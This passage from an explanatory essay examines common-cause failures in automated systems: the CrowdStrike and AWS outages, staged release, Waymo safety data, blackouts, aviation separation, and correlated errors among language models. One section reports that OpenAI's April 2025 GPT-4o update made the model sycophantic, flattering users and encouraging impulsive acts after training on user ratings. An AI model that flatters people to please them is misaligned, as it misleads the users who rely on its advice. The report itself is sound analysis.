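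The file contained rules for recognising attacks. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, rules of one type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch had been harmless for months because every earlier rule of that type accepted any value for the 21st. The new file had the first rule that checked it, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic checker should have rejected the file, but it had also been written as if the program supplied 21 values.

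This was a common cause in its purest form, and a backup computer was no help if it also ran Falcon.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many needed a technician to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, so an organisation's crashed computers all drew on the same reserve, its technical staff, who normally deal with a few broken computers a day. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

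CrowdStrike tested new versions of its program on small groups first, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered the rule files, which went to everyone at once. Automation had removed the time between release and installation, when a few early failures could have warned everybody else. CrowdStrike had given up that time so that computers could recognise new attacks quickly, and it gained no extra output from doing so.

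### Amazon's outage and metastable failure

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025 began with two automated processes in conflict. AWS rents computing services to other companies, and many of its services in northern Virginia depend on a database called DynamoDB. Other software finds the database through a list of internet addresses, which AWS updates automatically. The company's post-mortem describes how the list became empty:

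1. One program regularly writes a new plan for the list. Three copies of a second program put the plans into effect, so that the work continues if one copy fails.
2. One copy became unusually slow while applying an old plan. Another copy meanwhile applied a much newer plan and then started a clean-up process to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked at the start that its plan was the newer of the two, but the check was now out of date.
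4. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the addresses disappeared.

Each process did what its designers intended, and AWS had added the extra copies to make the service more reliable. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. DynamoDB failed at 2:48 a.m. local time, and the engineers restored the addresses at about 5:25 a.m.

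The recovery then caused an overload. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must keep renewing a lease, or temporary claim, on each of them, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the system tried to renew them all at once. There were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue.

Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which emptied the queues, and all the leases were back by about 8:30 a.m. Customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until the afternoon, partly because another system had a backlog of network settings to deliver. Automatic health checks made things worse by removing working equipment that had not yet received its settings. The virtual-server service recovered fully at 4:50 p.m. AWS reported all its services back to normal at 6:01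 p.m., more than 12 hours after engineers had corrected the original fault, though some still had backlogs to clear.

Computer scientists call an overload like the one in the lease system a metastable failure. It continues after its trigger is gone because the overload creates extra work that sustains it. Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

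Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A brief fault makes requests time out, and the users' software repeats each failed request once, so 160 arrive every second. The service cannot keep up, so requests continue to time out and the software continues to repeat them after the fault has ended. If the service had normally received 40 requests a second, the repeats would have raised the total to only 80, and it would have recovered by itself.

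The service works equally well at 40 and 80 requests a second until something goes wrong, so its owner may regard the unused capacity as waste. In this example the limit for safe operation is 50, half the limit for normal operation. Once the service is stuck, engineers have to fix the trigger and also reduce the load sharply, for example by rejecting most requests until the queue is empty. Robotaxis that block one another could have the same problem if each blocked car sent another request for help.

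### When ChatGPT changed for everyone

An update can change many copies of an AI model at once without stopping any of them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI later wrote that the model had flattered people, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

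OpenAI attributed this mainly to a change in training. A model like GPT-4o learns partly from reward signals, which are scores that indicate which answers are better. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

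OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem. That night it changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

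ChatGPT's increased flattery also had a common cause. Human advisers flatter people too, but they do not all become more flattering at the same time. The fault was harder to notice than a computer crash, because a user whose plan ChatGPT praised might be pleased and not suspect a problem. Asking again in a new conversation would not easily reveal the fault, since the same model would answer.

### What staged release catches

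Companies usually guard against faulty updates with staged release, in which they send a change to a small share of machines or users, wait, and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. The first group is often called a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas. Staged release restores some of the variety and delay that automatic updates remove, because machines run different versions for a while.

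If a fault affects a share p of users, the probability that a first group of n randomly chosen users includes at least one affected user is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. CrowdStrike's file crashed practically every computer that loaded it with an affected version of Falcon, so a first group of 100 would have been more than enough to reveal the fault. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a group of 1,000. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes a group of about 30,000.

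A trial lasting a week or even a year can miss a fault if nothing triggers it in that time, however large the first group is. The error in CrowdStrike's program had been on customers' computers since the spring but had no effect until a rule used the 21st value. Waymo's confirmation requests caused no trouble until a large blackout.

A small trial can also miss failures that appear only at full scale. In the illustrative fleet, eight cars in a blackout would occupy fewer than three of the 40 helpers. If the trial grew to 800 cars with the same staff, most of the cars would be left standing in the road. Testers can look for such failures by simulating a large fleet or reducing the number of helpers.

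The sycophancy update passed a small trial because OpenAI measured whether users liked the model, and they did. A longer trial with the same measure would probably have had the same result. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems in a model as a reason to block its release, even when other measurements look good, and will give more weight to testers' impressions.

Staged release also delays urgent updates. CrowdStrike now sends its rule files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. A customer who waits is better protected against a faulty file but stays exposed longer to the new attack the file is meant to detect.

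## Long-run failure rates: has automation made large failures more common?

The available records do not show that automation has made large failures more common, but such failures are so rare that a considerable change could go undetected in most of the records. Investigations cannot establish a trend because they start from failures. Measuring one requires a count of failures over many years, a measure of activity such as miles driven or hours flown, and a comparison, ideally with people doing the same work.

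### Driverless cars and injury crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. Waymo also calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 instead of 58.

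Waymo based the human rate on police records from the counties where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

Waymo's staff produced these figures, though they published the method in peer-reviewed journals and release the data for others to check. They could not adjust for the time of day. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and tired ones, so the figures do not show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.

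The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made a separate comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 64 crashes. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 per cent lower than human drivers', and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

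The two analyses agree closely on injury crashes, so the improvement in the average is convincing. This finding applies only to Waymo, because no other company discloses its driverless mileage. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

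These miles are much weaker evidence about faults that the whole fleet shares. If crashes are independent, 180 of them are enough to estimate the rate to within about 15 per cent. But a software fault can affect every car on the same day, so the rate of such faults has to be estimated from years of service, and putting more cars on the road does not add years. Waymo has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020. If a fault that made many cars crash together occurred on average once every ten years, there would be a 55 per cent chance of not seeing one in the first six.

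### A better average and a worse worst day

Suppose a city's hospital can treat 20 crash victims a day, and every crash injures one person. The city could have one of three fleets:

- **Varied drivers** have one crash a day on average, each independent of the others.
- **Identical cars** have the same average, but a single software fault causes all the crashes on one day in ten years.
- **Safer identical cars** have a fifth as many crashes. Half are independent, and a software fault causes the other half on one day.

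| Over ten years | Crashes | Crashes on the worst day | Victims the hospital cannot treat that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied drivers | 3,650 | About 6 | 0 |
| Identical cars | 3,650 | 3,650 | 3,630 |
| Safer identical cars | 730 | About 365 | About 345 |

The safer identical cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes than the varied drivers, but their worst day is about 60 times as bad. An analyst who studied only the first five years, before the fault appeared, would find 90 per cent fewer crashes and so overestimate how safe the cars are.

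The city's choice between the safer identical cars and the varied drivers depends on how much worse an injury becomes when the hospital is full. If an untreated injury is three times as bad as a treated one, the identical cars still do far less total harm. They do more harm than the varied drivers only if an untreated injury is more than about nine and a half times as bad. A large reduction in average failures can therefore outweigh the harm from rare days with many failures, unless simultaneous failures are much more damaging than separate ones.

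### Extreme price moves

*Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets* (2015) counts unusually large one-minute moves in American share prices since 2001. These moves became less frequent in the later years, but more shares tended to move together when one occurred. Automated trading spread over the same period, but the study cannot show that it caused either change because there was no comparable market that did not automate.

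Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, examined what fast traders do when prices move sharply. They used Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 that show whether a fast trader was on each side of a trade, and selected the 0.1 per cent of ten-second intervals with the largest price changes. For each interval, they compared how much fast traders bought and sold by accepting other people's offers with how much those traders bought and sold through their own resting orders.

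When one share moved alone, fast traders on average absorbed the imbalance that slower traders had created, for example by buying when others were selling heavily. But they took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares had extreme moves at once. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that fast traders caused the moves.

A likely reason for the difference is that a trading firm can afford a loss on one share if its other holdings are steady, but losses on many shares at once use up its capital. The firm's holdings all rely on the same capital, much as Waymo's cars rely on the same remote helpers.

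The result may also depend on the timescale. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that fast traders significantly worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds. They say this contradicts the finding of Brogaard and colleagues. Both findings could be correct if fast traders first push a price and then trade against the move within the next few seconds.

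Neither study can show whether extreme moves have become more common. A method that selects the most extreme 0.1 per cent of intervals always finds the same proportion, however calm or violent the market is. Both samples also come from a period when automated trading was already widespread.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, looked for sharp price changes within milliseconds and found more of them during the financial crisis. In at least 60 per cent of cases, the main cause was a large market order, an instruction to trade immediately at whatever price is available. Fewer than 40 per cent of the prices had recovered completely after 100 further trades. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extends this work to data from 2014 and 2021, and again finds that a shortage of resting orders is an important factor. Both findings fit the best-supported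 explanation of the 2010 flash crash.

### Large blackouts

Power companies have reported large blackouts for decades, so the record is longer than the one for robotaxis. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) analysed reports from 1984 to 2006 in *Large Blackouts in North America*. The industry had installed much more information technology to monitor and control the grid, so it seemed reasonable to expect fewer blackouts over that period.

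The researchers adjusted for growing demand, so a loss of 300 megawatts in 1984 counts as 498 megawatts on the larger grid of 2000. They also excluded blackouts caused by hurricanes, ice storms and other extreme natural events. Large blackouts had not become rarer, and there was not enough evidence to conclude they had become more common.

Blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from a median of 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 afterwards. This simple count is misleading because much of the increase was among the smaller of these blackouts, which companies may have begun to report more often.

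Trends in blackouts are especially hard to detect because blackout sizes vary so widely. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, found that a blackout ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve. On the western grid, about a quarter of the blackouts above 100 megawatts exceeded 1,000 megawatts, and blackouts above 10,000 megawatts occurred every 11 years on average.

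Large blackouts are rare, but they may do most of the damage because the cost of a blackout rises with its size. Carreras and colleagues estimate that the risk (probability multiplied by cost) from western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts is more than ten times that from blackouts between 100 and 1,000 megawatts, assuming that large blackouts also last longer. If cost is proportional to the power lost, the risk from the large ones is still more than twice as high.

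A heavy tail also makes the average nearly useless as a measure of progress. Western blackouts above 100 megawatts averaged about 1,500 megawatts, but the average for any single year would fall within 500 megawatts of that only 15 per cent of the time. Even the average for a decade would do so only slightly more than half the time. The true average could double from one decade to the next without a statistically clear change in the record. Carreras and colleagues warn against leaving out the largest events, a common way of making such figures look steadier.

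Researchers disagree about whether heavier loading cancels the benefit of grid upgrades. In one family of models, a blackout leads engineers to strengthen the lines that failed, demand then grows until the stronger lines are full again, and the grid stays close to the point where cascades become large. This cycle is an example of the law of stretched systems. If these models are correct, each blackout should influence others long afterward. Carreras and colleagues found a mild long-term correlation between blackouts on the eastern grid, but the evidence from the western grid was weaker and inconclusive.

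Hines and colleagues found little support in the data for a related claim, that the great blackout of August 2003 was larger than earlier ones partly because companies were running lines closer to their limits. The 2003 blackout affected 17 per cent of the American population, compared with 15 per cent in 1965, long before modern automation. Blackouts were 3.9 times as frequent between 3 and 7 p.m. as between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m., which fits the idea that heavily loaded grids fail more often, but afternoon storms explain part of the difference.

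The flat trend could mean that heavier loading used up the gains from better technology, or that the technology made little difference to large blackouts. Telling these explanations apart would require a long record of the lines' spare capacity as well as a record of blackouts.

More recent figures on transmission lines are mostly reassuring. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* describes transmission outages as becoming shorter and less severe. But a few years is too short a period to judge rare events. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), grid operators deliberately cut off customers for 22 hours in 2020, 71 in 2021, 56.5 in 2022, none in 2023 and 0.4 in 2024. The average is 30 hours, but the yearly totals vary too much for it to represent a typical year.

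NERC found in its 2026 report that the grid remained reliable in 2025 but had less margin for error (American Public Power Association, 2026). Breakdowns and other forced outages removed 9.2 per cent of conventional generation, up from the usual 7 to 8 per cent. According to NERC, quoted in Utility Dive, large coal plants and many gas plants were not built to start and stop as often as they now have to. Reserves are therefore shrinking mainly because power stations are ageing and being worked hard. Automation plays a clearer part in the sudden disconnection of data centres, and two such disconnections in 2025 each exceeded 1,000 megawatts.

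The automatic equipment that protects power lines itself fails at a measurable rate. *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, from WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, counts 53 incorrect operations against 1,223 operations in three months, or 4.3 per cent. Serious events on that grid usually occur less than once a year, so nearly all of these errors stay local. The average error rate does not identify the few that could combine, as several protection schemes did in the 2011 blackout.

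### Halving the distance between aircraft

The aviation industry deliberately halved a safety margin and has kept checking whether the smaller one is enough. Altimeters calculate height from air pressure, which changes more slowly with height in thin air, so the same pressure error causes a larger height error at high altitude. Aircraft above 29,000 feet therefore used to stay at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. In 1982, ICAO, the UN aviation agency, began studying a reduction to 1,000 feet, according to SKYbrary's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minima (RVSM)* (2025). Airlines began using the new distance over the North Atlantic in 1997 and in most of Europe in 2002.

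Reducing the minimum vertical separation between aircraft to 1,000 feet raised the number of usable levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from 7 to 13. Airlines used the gain from better altimeters and autopilots to increase capacity and save fuel, as the premise about operators predicts. But regulators first decided how much risk they would accept. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) sets a target level of safety of 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for technical errors in keeping height.

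Collisions are too rare for anyone to confirm this by counting them. In a region with 10 million flight hours a year, one accident every 40 years would exactly meet the target, so 20 years without one would be weak evidence that the region was meeting it. Monitoring agencies instead measure how far aircraft stray from their assigned heights, which they can do every day. They then estimate the collision risk from how often aircraft on neighbouring levels pass directly over each other and how likely their height errors are to add up to 1,000 feet.

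ICAO's *Review of the Guidance Material for Continued Safety Monitoring* (2023) lists the agencies' continuing duties in the Asia-Pacific region. They check that each aircraft has approval, monitor how well it keeps its height and assess the safety of the airspace every year. Two years after Europe adopted the new distance, EUROCONTROL's *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (2004) assessed whether that distance still met the criteria regulators had set beforehand.

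The reduced distance is still large compared with ordinary altimeter errors, which may not average more than 80 feet for an approved type of aircraft. Airlines also cannot fly closer than the rules allow, whereas carmakers choose their own following distances and data centres choose their own disconnection settings. Because the agencies measure the margin directly, they can see it shrinking before an accident, which grid operators in California could not do in 2011.

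Shared errors can even make aircraft safer, because only differences between their altimeter errors bring them closer together. At these heights, all pilots set their altimeters to the same standard pressure. When the real pressure is lower, every aircraft flies lower than its altimeter indicates, but by nearly the same amount, so the vertical distance between them hardly changes.

More accurate equipment does not help when a pilot or controller puts an aircraft at the wrong height, and it can remove the variation in position that used to make such mistakes survivable. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet flew towards each other at 37,000 feet on the same route over Brazil and collided, killing all 154 people on the airliner. Both aircraft were at the same height, so the reduced vertical separation was not the cause. But precise navigation had kept both close to the centre of the route,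 and with older equipment they would have been more likely to pass side by side. Over oceans, pilots may now fly up to two nautical miles to the right of the centre line, which restores some of the sideways variation that accurate navigation removed.

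## Tests of whether AI models make the same mistakes

Software engineers have tried to add variation on purpose, as pilots do when they fly slightly to the right of a route. Several people write the same program separately, and the finished programs vote on the result. Developers now hope to get similar protection by asking several AI models the same question. Both methods help only to the extent that the programs or models make different mistakes, and researchers have measured how much those mistakes differ.

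### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers call the older method N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), it dates from 1978, and its main drawback was cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. In a two-out-of-three vote, the two working programs outvote one that fails. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, the vote is wrong about three times in a million.

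In the classic test of independence, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a small anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

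Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. Eight programs failed together in two cases. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program written in California failed in all of those cases. By chance alone, the two would probably never have failed on the same case.

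Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. But the same mistake did not always make programs fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail.

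Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that the programmers were students, the program was small, the testing was light and nobody had imposed a strict development process. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with a published failure rate. They found no test of independence in the critics' results. A later NASA study of 20 programs, which used a development process close to the one the critics recommended, also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs, and all these experiments used small programs.

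Voting still reduced failures by a factor of about 17. A single program failed about 700 times in a million cases on average, and three programs voting together failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once, so shared mistakes removed most of the expected gain in reliability.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

People who never communicate can still fail together if they find the same things difficult. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into a formula. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. If two of them work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

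p² + the variance of θ,

where p is the average failure rate. Independence would give p² alone, so it holds only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 99 inputs in 100 are easy and no program fails on them, but 30 per cent of programs fail on the remaining one. The average failure rate is 0.3 per cent, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail 9 times in a million. But both actually fail 0.01 × 0.3² of the time, or 900 times in a million.

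Adding more versions makes the vote more reliable on inputs that fewer than half of programmers would get wrong, but it makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that more than half would get wrong. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each version fails in two of every 10,000 cases, and the designer wants a system that fails in fewer than one in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough, but their model requires 17.

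### Copies of one model

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that copying a program also copies its design faults. Unlike most programs, AI models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely word each time, so its copies give practically the same answer to the same question.

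Identical copies of a program may not fail together if their inputs or internal states differ. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on separate machines that were not exactly in step. The pairs survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many bugs appeared only in a particular state that the second machine was not in. In a separate experiment, researchers slightly changed inputs on which the Knight and Leveson programs had failed, then ran the programs again. Depending on the fault, they failed again between 0 and 99 per cent of the time. Small differences between copies can therefore protect well against a bug that appears only under exact conditions, but hardly at all against a misunderstanding that causes failures on many similar inputs.

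Randomness in an AI model's answers seems to give only modest protection against repeated mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in one model's separate answers to the same questions, compared with 0.42 between the errors of six different models of similar accuracy. Suppose that each model errs on 15 per cent of questions and that these are ordinary correlations, with each answer scored as right or wrong. When one answer is wrong, a second answer from the same model is then also wrong 83 per cent of the time, while an answer from a different model is wrong 51 per cent of the time.

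The figure of 0.80 is weak evidence about copies in general because it comes from a single model and every copy received the same questions. In practice, copies usually have different tasks, documents and instructions. These differences could make their failures more independent, as on the Tandem machines, but Chen's experiment does not measure by how much.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wu and others, which found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it had learned from. Changing the temperature or the prompt did not solve this. Shape of Code reports that people are trying N-version programming again because AI has made programs so cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may share more faults than the students' programs did.

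### Different models, similar errors

Kim and colleagues tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

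On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

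Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. Accurate models also made more similar errors than inaccurate ones, even when their companies and designs differed. Someone who combines the best available models is therefore combining those whose errors are most alike. These errors may be more alike partly because accurate models fail mainly on difficult questions, some of which have one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth.

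Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's answers. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the others' answers, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted any wrong answer it would also have given.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. The average score was about 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, so the models were far from interchangeable. But the chance level already accounts for wrong answers that most models tend to pick, so the score leaves out part of what the models have in common.

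Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models fail together. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to detect patterns shared by two models' answers. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the fifth of pairs with the least similar patterns averaged a score of 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the most similar fifth. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning had practically the same score as those whose answers differed least. A buyer could therefore choose two models whose answers differ in meaning and gain no protection against shared errors. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models by the compression measure makes a group more reliable.

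### Hiring with one model or many

If many employers use the same model to screen applicants, a person it underrates may be rejected by all of them. In a 2021 theoretical study of this kind of monoculture, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. This can happen without a sudden fault or unusual event. Two firms that use the same ranking will both overlook an applicant it places too low, but if the second firm makes its own ranking, it might notice that person.

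Kim and colleagues examined the theory by having 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, every firm offered the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get none. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, around 20 per cent got none. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants with no interview, but left it far higher than independent choices would. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable.

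A second simulation gave each firm one job to fill and matched firms with applicants. The researchers used their own ratings to measure applicant quality. Among the arrangements that used AI, a single shared model was the worst at getting the best applicants hired, as the theory predicts. Results were best when firms used the latest model from each AI company. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

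Applicants who found a job did better under monoculture, when all firms used the same model, because the applicants all the firms favoured had several offers and could choose the firm they liked most. This supports a prediction by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the study. Monoculture also made applying to more firms less useful. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job under monoculture, but raised it about sevenfold when firms chose at random.

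### When all 67 models are wrong

Correlations between pairs do not reveal how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models, A, B and C, take two tests of four questions each:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C wrong | A and B wrong |
| Question 2 | Only A wrong | A and C wrong |
| Question 3 | Only B wrong | B and C wrong |
| Question 4 | Only C wrong | Nobody wrong |

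On both tests, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models shares one error. Every pair therefore has the same correlation, but all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first test and on none in the second.

Chen measured joint failure directly by testing 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A system that took a vote among the models or chose between them could therefore have scored at most 94.8 per cent.

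Chen then calculated how many joint failures the pairwise correlations implied. In the main calculation, each AI model has a hidden score on each problem and fails if the score is too low. The models' scores are correlated just enough to reproduce the measured correlations in failure. The calculation predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1 per cent of problems. More detailed versions predicted 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, about half the observed rate. The predictions were probably too low because a few problems are hard for every model, much as Eckhardt and Lee described for programmers.

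The result is imprecise because it rests on 17 problems. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, and a true rate anywhere in that range could plausibly have produced 17 joint failures. An error in the answer key would count as a failure by every model, so a handful of such errors would noticeably change the rate. Chen found a similar pattern with even fewer cases, in which all 18 models tested failed on 5 of 63 programming problems.

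Multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it would be in ordinary use, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will nearly always pick the right answer, if only by luck. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for a written answer, there were 10 that every model got wrong.

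### What a mixture of models buys

A majority vote among models can beat the typical model but still fall short of the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models had failed independently, the vote would have scored about 0.98, so shared errors removed most of the potential benefit of voting.

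The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 0.75, so it would help someone who did not know which model was best. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody can use this without a way to recognise the right answer.

Chen's results on voting are similar. Chen tested majority votes in all 455 groups of three that can be drawn from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier one. The weaker members often outvoted the strongest. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

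Another approach is to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On the easier set, a perfect selector would have scored 96.7 per cent, compared with 92.3 per cent for the best model. Chen tried four automatic selectors, and none achieved a meaningful part of this gain. One, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, chose the same candidate every time.

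When many copies work separately, their answers are not combined by a vote, so the number of copies that are wrong at once matters more. The Colombian results allow a rough comparison between a population consisting only of the best model and one divided equally among all 15 models. The comparison assumes that all copies of a model give the same answer to a question, which is reasonable because Manrique and colleagues set the temperature to zero.

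| | Only the best model | Equal shares of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of wrong answers | 9.5% | 25% |
| Questions on which everyone is wrong | 29 | 5 |
| Questions on which at least 80% are wrong | 29 | 27 |

Mixing the models made complete failure much rarer but had little effect on near-complete failure, and it more than doubled the average error rate. Leaving out the weakest models would lower the error rate, but the rest would probably be more alike. Some of the 27 questions were unfair. A few asked about a document the models had not received, and one had contradictory figures in an answer option.

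Exams like these measure gaps in knowledge and reasoning, not faults that arise in only one company's product, such as ChatGPT's sycophancy after an update. Using models from several companies should protect better against such faults, because an update to one company's model leaves the others unchanged.

Variety also has drawbacks. Airbus used differently written programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the programs independent would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch specification mistakes, which every version would have shared.

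## Experiments with groups of AI agents acting together

AI agents are models that act as well as answer questions. They affect one another when they trade in the same market or send jobs to the same server, unlike models taking an exam, where one model's wrong answer does not change the next model's question. Researchers have simulated groups of agents to find out when similar behaviour helps the group and when it causes a failure.

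### Traders that read the same signal

Ross and colleagues first measured how similarly different models trade. They gave seven models 64 invented market situations, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then compared what remained in each of the 21 pairs of models.

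The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between capable models than between weak ones. Ross and colleagues measured capability with general tests unrelated to trading. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to this correlation. Because the models' errors are correlated, averaging even an unlimited number of models like these would only reduce the variance of the error to about half that of a single model. The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could affect all six.

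The researchers then simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were copies of one AI model, which received the current price and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

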